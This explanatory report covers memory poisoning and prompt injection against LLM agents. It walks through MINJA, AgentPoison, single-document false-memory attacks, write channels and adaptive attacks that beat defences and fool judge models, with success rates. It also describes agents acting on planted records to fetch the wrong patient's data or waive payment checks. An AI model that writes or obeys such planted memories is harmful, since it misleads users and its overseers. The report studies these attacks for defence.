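# Do a language model's stored lessons survive an attacker who controls what it reads?

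## How stored lessons change a model's behaviour and what an attacker can reach

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training normally ends before release, after which the weights stay fixed however many people use the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes two opposite errors that confuse the model with the product around it: that a chatbot remembers everything a person has told it, and that it remembers nothing.

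On its own, a model keeps nothing from one call (a single run from input to answer) to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to a function in a computer program that receives all its input afresh each time and has no variable that stores its history. Anthropic's programming interface for its Claude models works this way, so a program has to resend the whole conversation with every new message. Anthropic is also testing an option in which its own servers keep the conversation for a few minutes, which changes where the conversation is stored but not the model's weights.

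A model's context is all the text and images it receives for one answer. It usually includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, results from tools such as web search, and the current request. It may also include text from earlier sessions. A memory system is the software that saves this text and later puts some of it back into the context. A lesson is anything kept from earlier experience that should change later behaviour, such as a fact, a preference, a worked example or a rule.

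### The memory cycle

Let M_t stand for the contents of the store after session t. Two operations then describe the cycle:

M_t = U(M_{t-1}, session t)

c = R(M_t, x)

The update U produces the new store from the old store and the latest session. When a request x arrives, the retrieval step R selects some text c from the store, and the model answers with c and x in its context. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, use a similar scheme for agents, which are models that can also take actions such as sending email or running code. They divide the update into a formation step, which picks out what might be worth keeping, and an evolution step, which merges it with older entries, settles conflicts and discards what seems useless.

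A company might use an assistant to prepare payments. In one session, an employee corrects the assistant, telling it to confirm a new payee by phone before sending money, and the memory system saves this as a short note. Three weeks later, a colleague asks the assistant to pay an invoice from an unfamiliar supplier. The memory system compares this request with its notes, often using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and retrieves the one about payees. With the note in its context, the model asks for the phone call before it prepares the transfer.

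The lesson can fail at any of the three stages without an attacker. A summary may drop the word "new". A request to "settle the attached" may not resemble the note closely enough for retrieval to find it. The model may also prepare the transfer even with the note in its context.

Commercial products already follow this pattern. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session of Claude Code, a programming assistant, starts with a fresh context. Knowledge carries over through instruction files that the user writes and notes that Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory where the model can create, update and delete files, and read them when needed. In that design the model takes part in both U and R, so text that misleads the model in one session can also mislead it about what to save for the next.

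### Lessons in text and lessons in weights

A developer could instead train the model further on examples in which an assistant asks for the phone call. The lesson would then be stored in the weights and affect the model's behaviour without any note. Lin points out that such training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral model. This makes the lesson hard to erase by editing text, but also hard to inspect or correct, whereas the owner of a note can quickly read and fix it.

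Storing lessons as text also has a practical advantage, at least in some settings. *Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) compared it with training lessons into a model's weights, using a simulated robot arm that had to reach a cube. A "teacher" model retrieved lessons from its own past attempts, and "student" versions of the same base model learned from the teacher. Training on the teacher's behaviour and lessons raised success by one percentage point over a control that learned only the actions, a difference that chance could explain. Giving one student access to the teacher's stored lessons, with its weights unchanged, raised success by 34 points.

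Tu interprets this to mean that training passed on the average correction but lost the part that depended on the situation. The result comes from one training recipe, and on a harder task the advantage of retrieval shrank to six points and was no longer statistically clear. Tu also cites Wu and colleagues, who studied agents that operate computer screens and found that facts and procedures worked better in the context, while lessons worked better in the weights. Whether to store lessons in the context or the weights therefore remains an open question, and neither experiment involved an attacker.

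Some designs fall between the two. *LiveMem* (2026) describes a model with an additional internal state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates as it works. The state keeps a compressed trace of earlier text after that text has left the context. Like a note, it changes during use, but nobody can read the payee rule in it.

### What follows if only weights and context count

A model with weights θ and whole context C assigns a probability p_θ(y | C) to each possible answer y. In an ordinary model with fixed weights, the past affects these probabilities only through θ and C. If the payee rule exists only as a note, the weights are the same as if the employee had never made the correction. An attacker who can edit the context can remove the note and every trace of it, so that C is also the same. The model then assigns every answer the same probability as it would have without the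 correction. Stronger wording in the note cannot help, because the model never receives it.

The argument covers only the model, so other parts of the product could still provide protection. Payment software that refuses any new payee without a logged phone call would keep refusing, whatever the context contained. The argument also needs adjusting for systems that keep hidden state, as LiveMem does, because an attacker would have to replace that state too. Stored intermediate calculations can also count as hidden state. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a system could reach different decisions from the same visible text, depending on whether it reused saved calculations or repeated them.

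Attackers more often add text than delete it. The note stays in the context, but the attacker adds a claim that the finance department has already checked this supplier. Whether the model follows the note or the claim depends on how training has shaped its handling of conflicting text.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions to measure a related conflict, between a fact learned in training and a false sentence in the context. When the false sentence came directly before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and the models kept to well-known facts more often than obscure ones. Telling the models to answer from their own knowledge lowered the rate to between 6% and 71%, depending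 on the model. Each attempt used a single sentence that nobody revised after a failure, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often.

A memory system relies on this readiness to follow the context, because retrieved notes would otherwise have no effect, but it also allows a planted note to affect the model. For the model to keep following the payee rule despite a forged exception, its weights must make it treat the two texts differently. It can use their sources to tell them apart only if the memory system has recorded those sources. A record of where text came from and who was allowed to write it is called provenance.

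A rule's position in the context also affects how well it works. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compared safety instructions in a system prompt with small trained components that act on the model's internal activity at every token. In short contexts, both protected the model about equally well against a fixed set of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to drop its restrictions). The instructions became less effective as more text separated them from the attack, but the trained components did not. However, components trained on a control set of text made the model easier to attack.

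### Where the attacker stands

Because the context strongly affects how a model behaves, it is useful to rank attackers by how much of the context they can shape in someone else's session.

| Position | What the attacker can do | Consequence for the payee rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Send requests | Can argue against the rule in the attacker's own session; reaches colleagues only through a shared store |
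| Author of a document | Place text in a web page, email or file that the model will read | Can contradict the rule while the model reads, and may get a false exception saved |
| Writer to the store | Add entries and, with fuller access, change or delete them | Can plant an exception directly, or replace or erase the rule |
| Full-context control | Write, change or delete everything in the context | Can also forge a history in which the phone call has already taken place |

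An attacker who writes what a model reads relies mainly on prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that the model reads as data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. A recruiter's model that should only score the CV may follow the instruction. Unlike database software, a language model has no enforceable boundary between commands and data, because it only predicts the next token from all the text before it. Training a model to give priority to genuine instructions reduces the problem, but David C doubts that anyone will eliminate it, and he advises designers to limit the system's actions with ordinary software rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest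 LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that in August 2026 the security foundation OWASP put prompt injection first in its list of risks for the third year running, while acknowledging that recorded incidents were still few.

Attackers have succeeded from the lower positions too. Lin and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack in which a user who can only send queries gets the agent itself to write the harmful record into memory. With AgentPoison, an attacker who can write to the store needs to poison fewer than 0.1% of its entries to succeed at least 80% of the time. The two papers define and count success differently, so the table ranks the attacks by reach and not by how often they work.

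An attacker with limited access can also gain more. If an attacker can only write documents, but text from one ends up in memory, they have in effect written to the store. They may even be able to cause deletions without direct access to the store. Lin and colleagues note that a store which keeps its most recent or most often used entries may keep an attacker's text and drop legitimate text to make room.

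Many tests do not give the attacker the strongest position, which is control of everything the model reads. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that reach their tools through a common connection standard, assumes an attacker who cannot alter the weights or the fixed system instruction. It reports attacks on the surrounding software separately, so that a breach there does not count as a mistake by the model. However, anyone who calls a model through a programming interface routinely controls the full context. Anthropic tells developers that earlier replies in a conversation need not have come from Claude and that they may supply invented ones. Developers can use this legitimately, for example to show the model the kind of answer they want.

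### Why memory poisoning lasts

Ordinary prompt injection works only while the malicious text is in the context. When the employee starts a new session, the attacker has to get the text read again. In memory poisoning, the attacker gets false or harmful content into the store. Once U has saved it in M_t, R can return it for any later request that resembles it, long after the original web page has gone. The planting and the harm happen in different exchanges, so a filter that examines one exchange at a time never examines them together.

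Companies have tried this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts, from 31 companies, to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The links sat behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a page. Clicking one opened the assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked, and reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time. A simple provenance log would record the user as the source of these requests, even though the user never typed them.

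OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a case in Claude Code that went further. Cisco researchers turned one approved software installation into lasting control. The installed package altered the assistant's memory and the scripts that run automatically alongside it. Because Claude Code copied user memories into the system prompt, the attacker's text had the authority of an operator's instruction, and it stayed in force across projects and restarts. Anthropic then closed that route by no longer placing those memories in the system prompt.

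*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store a piece of text from authority for that text to direct a later action. A memory system may have good reason to save a supplier's email but no reason to let the email waive the phone call. Rewriting can blur this distinction because stored notes sometimes state a claim more confidently than the person who made it, as Lin and colleagues report from one study.

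Removing a poisoned entry may not remove its influence, since summaries and rules derived from it can preserve it. LinEra, a system that Lin and colleagues also discuss, deletes everything the memory writer produced from input that included the unwanted text. Forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73% of the derived memories when the writer had summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. Thorough cleaning can therefore delete many legitimate memories when each summary covers a long stretch of conversation.

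A robust memory system must therefore keep good lessons working under attack and prevent bad ones from taking hold. Either is easy to achieve alone. A system that saves nothing cannot suffer memory poisoning, but it will never learn the payee rule. One that obeys every note will keep the rule only until somebody plants an exception. Lin and colleagues therefore want evidence that a secure memory system still does useful work it could not do with its memory switched off. Defences that distrust outside sources have the same problem, because they block some true information. The supplier's email may be a forgery, or it may be an honest notice of a new phone number that the assistant needs to make the call.

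## How a memory attack is tested: one attack and its retest

In experiments, whether a memory system can keep good lessons and reject planted ones depends heavily on the setup. MINJA (Memory INJection Attack) is a useful example because a second team repeated it under different conditions and got much lower success rates. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed it for an attacker who has only an ordinary user account. They described it in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published in 2025 as *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*.

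In the earlier *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to the memory store. Their attack worked only when the victim's request contained a trigger, a short phrase that the attacker had chosen. They tested agents for driving, question answering and health records. The memory system retrieved a planted entry for 82% of triggered requests, and the attacker got the intended result in 63%. Lin and colleagues cite a success rate of at least 80% for AgentPoison, which matches the retrieval rate rather than the rate of intended results.

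### How the false records get into the store

MINJA's attacker can read the answers to their own queries but cannot change anyone else's request. The agents in the test use a store of worked examples shared by all users. Each example is a past query and the reasoning steps the agent produced for it. When a new query arrives, the memory system retrieves the three to five most similar examples, and the model tends to imitate their reasoning.

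Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the data of patient B. The ideal record would pair an ordinary question about A with reasoning that starts from a false link between the two patients and leads to looking up B. The attacker has to get the agent to write this record. They first ask an ordinary question about A and add text that supports the false link. The agent uses the link in its answer, and the memory system saves the exchange.

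The attacker then asks again with less of the extra text. The agent finds its own earlier answer among the retrieved examples and fills in the missing step from it. After several rounds the extra text is gone, and the store contains a normal-looking question paired with false reasoning. When a doctor later asks about A in the usual way, the agent is likely to retrieve that record. Each false record that the retrieval step R returns makes it easier to get the next one through the update step U.

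The attack needs a store that several users share, but Dong and colleagues note that giving each user a separate store would not stop an attacker who can pose as the victim.

### The original results

Dong and colleagues tested an agent that answers questions about hospital records, one that shops on a simulated website, and one that answers multiple-choice exam questions. The hospital questions came from two databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. With GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the underlying model, this gave six settings. In each setting, they ran nine experiments with different pairs of victim and target. In each experiment, they mixed 10 or 15 attack queries in random order with 30 or 50 harmless ones, then asked the agent 10 or 30 new questions about the victim term.

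On average, 98.2% of injections succeeded, and the agent followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of the later questions (the attack success rate). Injection success was over 95% in all six settings, but attack success was over 70% in only three, although a common summary of these results says it was over 70% on most datasets. Attack success was 57.0% on MIMIC-III, 68.9% on the exam questions with either model, 90.0% on eICU, and 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

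An injection counted as successful when the agent produced the false reasoning in reply to an attack query. The hospital and exam agents save every exchange, and the shopping agent saves those that satisfy the user, who in this case is the attacker. The injection score therefore measures how easily an attacker can lead the model into false reasoning, but not whether a more selective memory system would have kept the result.

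The stores were small, too. The hospital agent started with four harmless records and the others with none, so the attacker's queries made up at least a fifth of what the agents had handled by the end. A further test on three of the pairs raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100. Attack success on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but on eICU it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for the shopping agent it hardly changed. The authors suggest that planted records are harder to retrieve on MIMIC-III because its questions are short and look alike across patients.

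### The retest on health-record agents

In January 2026, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues retested the attack under conditions they considered more realistic, in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They used a hospital-records agent with MIMIC-III data and two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the attacks concerned one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a patient's last stay in intensive care, but the researchers generated 50 versions of the misleading text. They also varied the starting contents of the memory store, the number of attack queries and the number of records the memory system retrieved.

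| Starting memory | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Two of the six legitimate records concerned the victim patient, and four were general health queries. The memory system ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A plain question about a patient is closer by this measure to other plain questions about the same patient than to a question with extra text about someone else. The legitimate records therefore took most of the top three places. Doubling the attack queries from two to four made no significant difference.

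Retrieving more records brought the planted ones back into the model's context. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, a retrieval limit of ten probably returned the whole store, since six legitimate records and four attack queries make ten. Even so, the attack succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the store held only planted records. The correct examples seem to have helped even when the false ones were also in the context, by giving the model a competing pattern to imitate.

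The authors conclude that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack. But the number of records may matter less than they think, because the planted records compete only with those that resemble the victim's question. A newly admitted patient might have no such records.

The retest used different models from the original, a different measure of similarity and far fewer attack queries, so only a comparison between its own runs shows the effect of legitimate memories. Its injection score is hard to interpret because the authors explain it in terms of retrieval for one model and writing to the store for the other. For GPT-4o-mini, the score fell from 100% to 27% once the store held legitimate records, which they attribute to planted records failing to reach the context. For Llama, it stayed near 100%, which they attribute to the store accepting planted records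 that the model then ignored. The percentages also can't all come from 50 attempts, since 52.94% of 50 is not a whole number.

People easily drop the test conditions when they repeat results like these. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported MINJA's success rates from the original test (above 95% and 70%) as if they had been measured on the models used in the retest (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B).

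### A defence that failed in both directions

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also built two defences. The first, input and output moderation, checks a query before the agent runs it and checks the answer before the memory system saves it. The second, memory sanitisation, gives every candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1, saves only records with high scores, and lowers the scores as records age. They tested the two defences together against 101 attack queries, once with GPT-4o-mini and once with Gemini-2.0-Flash. In each run, the same model served as both agent and guard.

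With GPT-4o-mini, the sanitisation step rejected all 23 candidate records that reached it, including harmless ones, so the memory contained no poison only because it stayed empty.

With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each a perfect score. Of these, 54 were poisoned, so the attacker had supplied about two thirds of the memory. A second check at retrieval would not have helped, because it relied on the same scores. The scoring even used the dataset's correct answers for comparison, which a hospital would not have for a new question.

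### Choices that a test has to make

The two MINJA experiments differ on most of the points that anyone designing such a test must settle.

| Design choice | Dong and colleagues | Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Ordinary user of a shared store | The same |
| Starting memory | None or four harmless records, with 30 to 50 harmless queries mixed in | None or six legitimate records |
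| Scores for write, retrieve and use | Production of false reasoning, and use | Use, and an injection score with a shifting meaning |
| Matched run without the attack | Yes, on harmless questions | None reported |
| Ordinary task performance | Change in score on 10 or 30 questions per pair | None reported |
| False positives | Harmless queries flagged by a detector | Harmless records rejected, without a rate |
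| Sign of success | False reasoning in the answer | Use of the wrong patient's identifier |

Separate scores for writing, retrieval and use show at which stage an attack fails. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured all three in stores that already held 2,000 harmless entries. It compared plain storage with three memory systems (A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0) that use a language model to select and rewrite what they save. The table gives the results for MINJA against an agent that answers financial questions. "Retrieved" means a planted record came first in the search results, and the last column gives accuracy on ordinary questions without and with the attack.

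| Store | Written | Retrieved | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain storage | 100% | 36% | 29% | 87% → 44% |
| A-Mem | 63% | 33% | 17% | 87% → 69% |
| LangMem | 98% | 1% | 1% | 86% → 80% |
| Mem0 | 53% | 17% | 14% | 91% → 69% |

LangMem stored nearly every planted record but almost never retrieved one. It would have ranked as the weakest of the three selective systems if only the first stage had been scored. Scoring only the last stage would have missed how much false material it had stored, which could become harmful if a developer changed the retrieval method. *MemoryDojo* (2026) follows planted text over time, through an ordered series of sessions.

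Across all the stores and agents, MINJA succeeded between 1% and 45% of the time. Wang and colleagues ran this retest while presenting their own attack, and their version of MINJA may not be the strongest possible. Their attack, which they designed for stores that rewrite what they save, succeeded between 77% and 99% of the time. With a single planted record, retrieval stayed above 95% as the number of harmless records grew from 1,000 to 7,000. MINJA's low success rates are therefore weak evidence that the same stores are safe against other attacks.

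Which component decides what to save also matters. When separate memory software wrote the memories, the attack by Wang and colleagues succeeded 88% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 as the answering model. In Hermes, an open-source agent where the model itself decides what to remember, the attack succeeded 12% of the time with the same model, and only 20% of the planted records reached the store. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the model being better at refusing to save harmful text than at ignoring it once it comes back as a memory.

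A matched run repeats the test without the attack and keeps everything else the same. Without one, researchers cannot tell damage from errors the agent would have made anyway. Dong and colleagues found that poisoning lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by an average of less than two points for the hospital and shopping agents and ten points for the exam agent. Results for single pairs ranged from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 20. Each exam pair had only 10 questions, so one changed answer moves the score by 10 points, and single-pair results are weak evidence compared with the averages. If a model learns during use, researchers also need a matched run with its weight updates switched off.

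Defences need the same comparison, because they can block harmless text. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious queries. With an instruction written for the hospital agent, it caught 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III but none of the 225 against the shopping and exam agents. With a general instruction, it caught 123 of the 135 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. At those rates, if ten queries in every thousand were attacks, it would catch nine of them and flag about 670 harmless queries, and staff would soon stop reading the warnings.

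The last step is to decide whether the attack worked. A program can check for the wrong patient number, but identifying many harms requires judging meaning, and researchers often use another language model for that. An attacker's text can mislead this judge as well as the agent. When Gemini-2.0-Flash had both roles, it gave perfect scores to 54 poisoned records.

### Attackers who revise after each failure

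All the attacks described so far follow a fixed recipe. A real attacker can learn from a failure and try something else, and in an adaptive attack the attacker does this with knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to retest 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of the defences added protective wording to the context, while others trained the model on known attacks, filtered its inputs or relied on a hidden check. The attack success rates originally reported were near zero for most of the defences, but under adaptive attack they rose above 90% for most of the 12.

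In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed candidate texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to produce the next candidates. More than 500 people also attacked the defences by hand in a competition held for the study. On a selection of the tasks, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore still fail against a person.

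Against a defence that relied on a hidden check, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the check worked and 95% of the time with it. The researchers reviewed every successful attack by hand because they had found that automatic judges could also be manipulated.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all, not how much computing an attack would need. They acknowledge that a filter that stops careless attackers can still be worth having. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the 12 cannot be ranked from their figures.

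None of the 12 defences protects a memory store, but Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with one that does, a filter that discards unusual-looking text before the memory system saves it. At its strictest setting, the filter reduced AgentPoison's success rate to zero, but the team's own attack still succeeded 40% of the time. The filter also discarded useful memories, so accuracy on ordinary questions was 71% at that setting, compared with 86% at the most lenient one. Anyone testing stored safety lessons faces the same problem, because an attacker can revise the attack against those lessons.

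An attacker may find it harder to adapt to a memory system than to a chatbot, because the effect of a planted record can appear days later in another person's session, where the attacker cannot see it. But an attacker who can install the same software privately can practise on that copy first, so a cautious test should allow for that.

### How much a run of failures can prove

Suppose a defence stops all of 100 attempts. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^100. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is

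p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.030

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 3%. When no attempt succeeds, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. In the retest, even 50 failures out of 50 for Llama would have been compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. The gap between Llama's 0% and GPT-4o-mini's 7% may not reflect a real difference between the models.

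Small rates matter because attackers can try again. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. For an attack on a shared memory, one success may be enough, since the record can go on affecting other users after the attacker has left. At the 3% rate that 100 clean attempts cannot rule out, the chance over 50 attempts rises to about 78%.

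Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is often untrue in memory tests. In each of MINJA's hospital experiments, all 30 test questions drew on the same poisoned store. Nine such experiments produce 270 answers but include only nine separate attempts to poison a memory. The calculations also apply only to attacks like those in the test. A hundred failures by a fixed attack put no limit on the success rate of an attacker who changes the method after the first failure.

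## False memories planted through documents

MINJA's attacker needs an account on a system whose users share one memory. Many assistants instead keep a private memory for each user. A stranger can't use that person's account, but may still be able to get the assistant to read a document. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single document could make an assistant save a false memory about its user and act on it in a later conversation.

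In the payee example, a supplier might send an employee a price list with extra text in it. The employee asks the assistant for a summary, gets a normal one and closes the file. But the extra text has also caused the assistant to save a note that this employee wants the supplier's invoices paid without a phone call. When an invoice arrives a month later, the note looks like the employee's own preference.

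### One document, six assistants

The attacker in this test controls only something the assistant reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. They cannot see or change the weights, the system prompt or the memory store. They do not know how the system retrieves memories, and they take no part in the later session.

Pulipaka and colleagues wanted one wording that would work in any document and for any false memory. An automated search proposed wordings, tried them on a small stand-in model and revised them after failures. The team then tested candidates on two older Claude models and chose the best. The search used none of the six models in the final test, so the results measure how well a fixed attack carries over to new models. An attacker who tuned the text to one assistant might do better.

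The final test used 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document and a false memory to plant. The memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or character in 500 pairs ("behaviour") and what an agent should do with its tools in the other 200 ("agent action"). The researchers tried two memory designs. In one, the model saves memories itself through a memory tool, as in ChatGPT and Claude. In the other, a separate memory manager reads the conversation and selects what to save. The researchers counted a write only when a judge model found that the saved text kept the attacker's meaning.

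The table gives the share of pairs in which the false memory reached the store.

| Model | Behaviour, model saves | Agent action, model saves | Behaviour, separate manager | Agent action, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
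| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

The two figures in Pulipaka and colleagues' abstract, 99.8% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Kimi K2.6, come from the first column, where the model saved its own memories. They represent 499 and 475 of the 500 behaviour pairs. They measure only whether the false memory was saved, before any later conversation.

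A separate manager saved fewer false memories in every case. But in the MemPoison tests, separate memory software saved more of them than Claude Opus 4.6 did when it chose its own memories. Moving the decision about what to save out of the main model is therefore not reliable protection.

The software around the model also affects how many false memories it saves. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when the researchers ran it with a memory tool and document format like those of Claude or Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still resisted most agent-action memories in more permissive set-ups, which the researchers suggest may be due to its safety training. It also refused openly more often than other models, which tended to ignore a failed attack without telling the user.

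### From a saved memory to a changed action

Claude saved too few of the planted memories about agent actions to test the later stages on those alone, so Pulipaka and colleagues tested retrieval and use separately. They put 400 of the false memories in a store with harmless ones and started new sessions without the original document. They tested memories about behaviour in conversations of three to six turns, and memories about agent actions in tasks in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Half of the requests were related to the false memory's topic and half were not, so each rate below is based on about 100 sessions per model.

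| Stage | Behaviour, related | Behaviour, unrelated | Agent action, related | Agent action, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, as a share of planted memories | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Used, as a share of sessions with the memory in the context | 42–85% | 0–6% | 60–89% | 6–17% |

Depending on the model, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of related sessions in which the false memory was already in its context. Pulipaka and colleagues call this range a retrieval rate in their introduction, but in their results they report retrieval rates of 94% to 98% across models.

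For related requests, attacks that passed all three stages made up 41% to 74% of the behaviour tests and 3% to 66% of the agent-action tests. For unrelated requests, the figure never exceeded 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how much the stages can differ. It followed a false memory in 60% of related agent tasks, but it had saved only 6.5% of such memories in the first place. Multiplying its rates for writing, retrieval and use gives

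0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.037

or about 4%. A person who moved an existing store of memories to Claude would lose most of that protection, because the poisoned notes would already be there.

The difference between related and unrelated requests suggests that the attack works because the false memory seems relevant to the task. A false preference about invoices looks like useful background when the task is to pay an invoice, and the model can use it while appearing to do what the user asked. An attacker can exploit this by wording the memory to resemble likely requests.

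Some of the test set-ups relied on leaked or reconstructed system prompts, so the team also tried attacks by hand on live products. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24 of 25 and Kimi in 22 of 25. These attacks had already succeeded in the main test, so the results confirm that the attack works on live products but cannot be used to estimate how often attacks succeed in general.

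### Instructions not to save

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to save memories prompted by outside documents. With such an instruction, Gemini saved none of the false behaviour memories and Claude saved 21%, but GPT-5.4 still saved 97%. Refining the instruction by automated search lowered the rate to about 6% or less on all six models.

They then reran the attacker's search with this defence in place. Kimi's rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% and GPT-5.5's from 1.2% to 15.2%, while Claude's and Gemini's stayed at zero. However, the new search did not always find a stronger attack. Against the simple instruction, the new attack got GPT-5.4 to save 56% of the agent-action memories, compared with 83.5% for the original attack. A real attacker would keep whichever version worked better, so the zeros for Claude and Gemini may partly reflect a weak search.

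The instruction appeared to interfere little with normal use, because the models still saved memories when users directly asked them to. But the test did not cover users who want the assistant to learn from a document, such as a supplier's honest notice of a new phone number.

### Four routes into memory

A document can reach the store in ways other than a direct command to save something. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe four write channels, which differ in what starts the write and what decides its content. The last column applies each channel to the payee rule.

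| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | How a false exception could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to save something | The text itself | The supplier's file asks for the exception to be saved |
| Standing policy | Any new content that the agent meets during a task | The model's judgement of what is worth keeping | The file presents the exception as normal company practice |
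| Compaction | A full context or the end of a session | The model's summary of what happened | The file repeats the exception, so the summary treats it as important |
| Experience to procedure | A completed task, a correction or a recovery from an error | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | A task completed without the phone call becomes a saved procedure |

A rule that blocks explicit commands covers only the first channel, because in the others the model writes the false memory itself while working as designed.

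To measure the risk, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases. Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent works on a task that involves an attacker's text, and a judge model then checks whether the agent's memory store contains the attacker's instruction. In the second, the user makes a related request, and the researchers check whether the agent's response reflects the planted memory. They tested OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B.

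OpenClaw saved the attacker's instruction in 34% of cases, and 17% of the saved instructions affected the second session. For Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. These are averages over the types of attack each agent can face. Multiplying the two rates for each type and then averaging the products gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to two design choices. Hermes has a broader policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters, which an attacker can trigger with a long text. When the attack was a false statement presented as an ordinary fact, Hermes saved it in 65% of cases and OpenClaw in 8%. Hermes also copies its saved memories into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model decides to search for them, so a poisoned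 note may go unread.

Both agents ran the same model, so the difference must come from the software. The two agents differ in several ways, so it is harder to tell how much each design choice contributed. A more careful model may offset a permissive policy, as Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to do when it ran Hermes in the MemPoison tests.

MPBench may understate the risk in some settings. For email, Slack messages and web pages, it gives the agent the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted outside data, a warning that a real agent may not get.

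The behaviors that make Hermes easier to poison also make a memory useful over long projects, because an agent that has to decide to search its memory may never retrieve the payee rule.

### Why filters for prompt injection miss false facts

Dash and colleagues also tested four filters designed to detect prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to examine incoming text. It caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. DataFilter caught 23% and flagged 53% of harmless texts.

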